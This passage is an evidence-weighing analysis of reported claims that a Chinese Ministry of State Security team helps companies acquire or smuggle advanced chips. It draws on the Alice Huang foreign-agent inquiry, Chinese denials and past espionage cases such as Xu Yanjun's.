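Some claims about the team are more likely to be true than others, even though the same officials made them. If the team smuggles chips for companies, it also helps them acquire chips, so the claim that it helps companies acquire chips is at least as likely to be true as the claim that it smuggles them. The claim that the team exists is more likely than either, because the officials could be right that it exists and wrong about what it does.

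### Officials from three regions

Buckley has reported on China's leadership for many years, and Barnes covers the American intelligence agencies. Their newspaper requires at least one editor to know who an unnamed source is, so the officials probably exist and hold the kind of jobs the report describes. The greater risk is that they were wrong or presented an inference as a fact.

Officials from Asia, the United States and Europe are better sources than officials from a single service, but how much better depends on how each of them learned about the team. If each service were wrong about such claims one time in five, and made its mistakes independently, three services would all be wrong less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If all three had read the same intercepted message, they would all be wrong one time in five, as often as one service alone.

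None of the accounts of the Times report indicates whether the officials had separate evidence about Chen's team. Allied services share intelligence, and an official may not know where a shared report came from. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials cited several sources for the claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. Most of the detail came from one defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned and who later admitted he had lied.

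Some of the officials may also have wanted tighter export controls. The report appeared two days after the American rule on remote access took effect, while the Commerce Department was inviting comments on it. Officials who opposed the sale of H200s to China had a reason to talk about Chinese spies and chips that month. An official in a country that smugglers use might prefer to blame a foreign intelligence service rather than lax customs checks at home.

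The officials' account could be true even if they want tighter export controls, since someone who had seen good evidence of such a campaign would probably want them too. But that motive gives more reason to doubt some claims than others. Whether the team reports to Chen or to one of his deputies makes no difference to export policy, so an official had little reason to exaggerate that. The smuggling claim is the most useful to someone arguing for tighter controls, and it has the least detail behind it.

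### Repetition and confirmation

Repetition by other outlets does not make the story better supported. The Indian newspapers that ran PTI's copy, for example, add no evidence. Joske spoke to the Times but did not confirm the claim about the team. Independent confirmation would have to come from a newspaper with its own sources, a government statement or a legislator who had seen the intelligence.

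Fan suggested watching for a new indictment that connects the ministry to a specific chip deal. That would give outsiders a dated transaction to examine, and prosecutors would have to prove the connection in court.

Mike Turner, a Republican member of the House from Ohio, complained in a television discussion taped on 3 December that the administration had not shared information with the House. He added that the House's inquiry into Nvidia had excluded the House Intelligence Committee, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). If Turner is right, the silence of members of Congress about the team is little reason to doubt the officials, because many of the members who would be expected to confirm its existence may not have had the chance to learn about it.

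Senators seem to have seen more. On 6 December Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and its incoming chairman, told CBS that "we've reviewed some of the basic intelligence". He was answering a question about how law enforcement had handled the information on Alice Huang, so he did not confirm that Chen's team exists.

### Leaked papers on chip engineers

Documents that did not come from the officials give some support to the claim that the ministry gathers intelligence on the chip industry. In the Newsweek article *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, Feng and Tatlow (2026) describe documents from a data centre at Jinan University in Guangzhou. The centre says it opened in 2021 on orders from the United Front Work Department, the party body that cultivates influential people outside the party, including ethnic Chinese abroad. NetAskari, a newsletter that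 follows Chinese hacking, found the documents first.

Researchers at the university searched LinkedIn, Google Patents, Facebook and Twitter and found more than 12,000 people who work in the chip industry worldwide. They picked about 440 ethnic Chinese professionals, then narrowed the list to 11 "leading talents". The papers map the professional contacts of one employee of a Taiwanese chip company and note his positive attitude to mainland chip firms. They recommend following such people over the long term, approaching them through alumni and hometown associations, and introducing them to Chinese companies. The stated purpose is to help China overcome technological barriers in semiconductors.

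Many documents in the wider collection name the officials listed as their readers, and the state security authority of Guangdong province is often among them. Feng and Tatlow could not confirm that the authority had read the documents. The university also had a reason to exaggerate, because researchers in China gain status when senior officials read their work.

If the reading lists are accurate, a provincial office of the ministry was receiving research from a centre that profiled people in the chip industry. But the research supported recruitment for China's own industry, and it came from the United Front system. The papers make it more plausible that the ministry collects this kind of information, but they don't show that Chen set up a team in Beijing to do so.

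### The foreign-agent inquiry

After the Times reported on the team, CBS News reported on 6 December that the Justice Department was investigating Alice Huang for "possible crimes related to acting as an agent of a foreign government" (quoted in Political Wire's *Justice Department Investigating Alice Huang*, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *DOJ Probes Ex-Megaspeed Executive Alice Huang Over Alleged Foreign-Agent Violations, CBS Reports* that CBS relied on people familiar with the matter and that the inquiry is separate from the one into Megaspeed's chips. Prosecutors have not charged her.

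Investigators are looking at two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do certain political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign client to register with the Justice Department. Section 951 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone stole a secret.

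Prosecutors have to show that the person agreed to work under a foreign government's direction. An asset who did not know whom she was serving could hardly have agreed to this. Alice Huang also lived and worked mainly in Asia, and the law covers conduct inside the United States. Even if the ministry was using her, prosecutors may never charge her because they can't prove what she knew or where she acted.

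*Face The Nation 12-06-2026* (Christopher, 2026) reproduces a transcript in which Warner described the evidence. He confirmed "ongoing FBI investigations involving Ms. Huang" and credited Section 702, which lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. That surveillance could have targeted Alice Huang herself or somebody in China she was talking to. Messages to a known ministry officer would be much stronger evidence than messages to a business partner, and Warner did not say which the agencies had.

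Warner's statement is better evidence than another unnamed official's would be, because he was speaking on the record about intelligence that colleagues on his committee could check. He may have had political reasons for making it. He was criticising President Trump for defending Jensen Huang, and supporters of Section 702 like to point to its successes because Congress has to renew it from time to time.

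According to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), the interviewer, Margaret Brennan, told Warner that the CIA director had spoken about the matter the day before, and that the agency had identified Jensen Huang's contact with Alice Huang as a national security concern. That doesn't amount to calling Alice Huang a spy, since the head of a company under investigation for diverting chips would be a worrying contact for Nvidia's chief executive even if she had never dealt with Chinese intelligence.

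Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence asset. His opinion is weak evidence because the target of a successful operation would think the same, and he has his own reputation to protect.

### What China has denied

PTI and Faisal both report that China rejected the spying allegations as "pure fabrication", but neither says who made the statement or when. Both present it as a response to the espionage allegations around Alice Huang, not to the report on the team. PTI quotes it after a passage on companies linked to her family, and Faisal quotes it next to a statement that she did not comment.

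The Foreign Ministry's dated replies also concern her. On 30 October, the day after the Times first wrote about the two Huangs, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the report was based on "groundless speculation" and was an attempt to smear China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). When reporters asked him on 9 November about Nvidia's inquiry into its chief executive, Guo called the "so-called Chinese spy allegation" groundless and "nothing but a smear against China", according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). Grantham-Philips, writing that week, used "unsubstantiated", which may be another translation of the same remark.

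Three days later the Foreign Ministry went further, accusing Washington of using false spying claims as a pretext for restricting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Tells U.S. Not to Use Nvidia Spy Allegations* (2026) identifies the speaker as Mao Ning and reports that she also said scientific progress depends on innovation and cooperation. The word "fabrication" may come from that day too, since a headline from around 12 November in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) says China accused the United States of making up a story.

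These dated statements all came before 21 November, so none of them can be an answer to the report on the team. Faisal writes that the Ministry of State Security did not respond when the Times asked about the campaign, and the four accounts include no other reaction to the report. The ministry could have replied on the messaging service WeChat, where it has run a busy public account since 2023 and often writes about foreign spying. But its silence is not an admission, because few intelligence services answer questions about a particular operation, real or not.

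A denial would not have settled much either. When the United States announced in October 2018 that it had Xu Yanjun in custody, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the accusation was "made out of thin air", but a jury convicted Xu three years later.

### The case against Xu Yanjun

Xu's trial provides the most detailed public account of how the ministry pursues a foreign company's technology. Xu was a deputy division director in the ministry's Jiangsu provincial department. In 2017 a contact at an aeronautics university in Nanjing invited an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk there. Xu met the engineer in June under a false name, posed as an official of the science association, and paid his travel costs and a $3,500 fee. The engineer did not know that Xu was an intelligence officer.

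The FBI found out about the trip later that year and persuaded the engineer to cooperate. In January 2018 Xu asked him for design and specification details, and GE helped the FBI prepare a document that was safe to send. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. The two arranged to meet in Belgium that spring, and police arrested Xu there. Prosecutors showed the jury his messages and material recovered from his phones' online backups. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, and the United States freed him in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

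Several features of the case match the methods attributed to the ministry in the chip story. Xu had a respectable cover and began with a harmless request. The engineer at first did not know whom he was helping, and Joske says the ministry is comfortable with unwitting help of this kind. The case also shows that officers will take risks for a commercial product. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, describes how the Jiangsu department has targeted American aerospace technology over the past decade, so Xu's operation was not an isolated case.

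Still, Xu worked for a provincial office and was in an American jail before Chen became minister. He wanted information, which an engineer can carry on a laptop. Getting 1,000 servers into China takes money, warehouses and shipping papers, which a good recruiter of engineers might know nothing about. Xu's trial therefore makes the intelligence side of the officials' account more plausible than the smuggling side.

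The case of Ji Chaoqun, one of Xu's recruits, suggests what evidence prosecutors would need against Alice Huang. Ji, a Chinese student in Chicago, bought background reports on eight people who worked in science and technology in the United States. He emailed the reports to China in an attachment labelled as exam questions. In 2022 a jury convicted him under section 951, the law that investigators are reportedly considering in Alice Huang's case. Prosecutors had Ji's messages with the ministry's officers and a recording of him talking to an undercover agent, but they have published no comparable evidence about Alice Huang.

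### Companies, chips and smuggled goods in earlier cases

Americans have accused the ministry of working through businesses more often than they have proved it. According to ITIF, Xu Zewei, whom Italian police arrested in July 2025 at Washington's request, worked for a Shanghai technology company while allegedly taking hacking instructions from the ministry's Shanghai bureau. In 2021 American prosecutors charged people linked to the ministry's Hainan department with breaking into defence, aviation and technology companies. University staff had allegedly helped the department find hackers and linguists. These cases fit Joske's remark about business cover, but in both, outsiders allegedly worked for the ministry, whereas in the account of Chen's team the ministry works for the companies.

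Trials over stolen chip technology provide less support. Wei Pang and Hao Zhang both earned doctorates at the University of Southern California. According to ITIF, Pang then joined Avago, which made the filters that let wireless devices such as phones pick out one radio signal from many. A judge convicted Zhang of economic espionage in 2020 for stealing trade secrets from Avago and from his own employer, Skyworks. The case connected the theft to Tianjin University, which planned to manufacture the filters, and not to the ministry. American law counts a theft as economic espionage if the thief means to benefit any part of a foreign government, including a state university, so a conviction on that charge is not evidence that an intelligence service took part.

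An older case is closer to what the officials describe. In 1993 a federal court in Virginia convicted Bin Wu, a Chinese businessman based there, and two associates over illegal exports of night-vision equipment to China. Nicholas Eftimiades, an American intelligence analyst, wrote in a 1994 book that the ministry had recruited Wu in China and sent him to the United States to start a business and buy technology. If so, the ministry was already using a trading company to get controlled hardware out of the United States more than 30 years ago. But Wu's purchases were far smaller than the shipments in the Super Micro case, and he was serving the Chinese state rather than helping private companies get equipment for themselves.
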